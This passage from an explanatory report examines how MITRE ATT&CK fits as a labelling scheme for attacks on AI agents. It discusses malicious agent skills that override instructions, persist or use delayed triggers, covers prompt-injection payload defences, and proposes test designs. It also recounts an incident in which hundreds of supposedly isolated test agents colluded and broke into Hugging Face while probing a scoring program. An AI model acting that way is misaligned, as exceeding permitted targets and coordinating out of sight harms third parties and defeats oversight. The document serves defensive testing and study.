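Liu and colleagues put attempts to override an agent's instructions or manipulate its behaviour under Impact, along with privilege escalation, which has its own tactic in ATT&CK. The two agent-specific patterns account for 158 of the 174 features under Impact. A reader who knows ATT&CK might see that 69.4% of the skills fall under Impact and wrongly conclude that they damaged systems or data. Leaving Impact out lowers the average from 2.9 phases per skill to 2.2, which is still too many for one label.

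The six phases omit Persistence, although the researchers name it as one of the attackers' three main goals. One skill reopened a connection to the attacker every 30 seconds, which ATT&CK users would probably record as Persistence. The researchers may also have missed delayed attacks because they limited each run to 60 seconds. In a sample of 413 suspicious skills that they had not confirmed as malicious, 93.2% contained a trigger that did not activate within that limit.

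A better test record would list each harmful step in a skill with its own label and check. Testers would need the same for AdvCLI's multi-stage chains. The suite can still count the whole skill as one attack when calculating the overall success rate.

### Harm that starts without an attacker

Every success rate in the earlier sections comes from a test that begins with a hostile input. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive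 seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

A suite of hostile inputs doesn't test for this, because no outsider had to trick the agents. An attack success rate can't measure it either, because there are no attempted attacks to count. A tester would need to divide the number of harmful actions by the number of ordinary tasks or hours of operation.

ATT&CK's labels could still describe much of what the agents did, because breaking into a server is the same action whether a person or a program decides to do it. But the labels wouldn't show that the target was out of bounds. A cybersecurity evaluation asks the agent to attack only certain machines, so the same technique can be correct on one machine and harmful on another. The test record therefore has to list the permitted targets.

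Testers can look for such behaviour by giving agents difficult but legitimate tasks, leaving a realistic opportunity to cross a boundary, and monitoring what they do. The test should include groups of agents as well as single ones, since testing one agent at a time couldn't reveal cooperation between hundreds. It would also need many runs. If an agent crosses the boundary once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen.

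### Why ATT&CK is still useful

Most of these problems come from using ATT&CK for more than MITRE designed it to do. It still has advantages over a list that each research team invents for itself when the task is to describe what an attacker does to a computer.

One advantage of ATT&CK is that security teams already know it. MITRE calls it a common language for defenders, which helps when an AI researcher reports a weakness. If a test shows that an agent can be tricked into creating a scheduled task, the researcher can report T1053, and the company's security team can look up which logs to check. The researcher would have to explain a private label such as "delayed agent compromise".

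The connection to real attacks also gives testers a reason to choose one case over another. For example, they might choose a case in which an agent creates a scheduled task over an invented one, because attackers have used scheduled tasks in many documented intrusions. The strength of this connection depends on how accurately the test case is mapped to an ATT&CK technique. An ATT&CK label shows that an action is worth preventing, but not that anyone has carried it out through an agent.

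ATT&CK can also be used to find existing defences. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* checks the 706 entries in v20 against a US government catalogue of security measures and lists at least one measure for 466 of them (66%). The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which made the original mapping, found that no measure applied to another 96. The remaining 144 are missing from the mapping because it was made for v16.1, which is almost two years older than v20.

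The new prompt injection entries are too recent for that mapping, so the link is weakest where agents differ most from ordinary software. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, has a similar gap. It connects attacks to defences through digital artifacts, which are files, messages or other objects. Its page for the ATLAS entry on indirect prompt injection, MITRE's *Indirect*, has none yet. MITRE added no new Enterprise mitigations in ATT&CK v20, although existing ones may apply.

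A company that can't reliably stop an injection can still defend against its payload. For example, to prevent a planted instruction from getting an agent to upload a password file, the company can deny the agent access to the file or block connections to unknown servers. These measures don't depend on the model recognising the attack, and they also work against human intruders.
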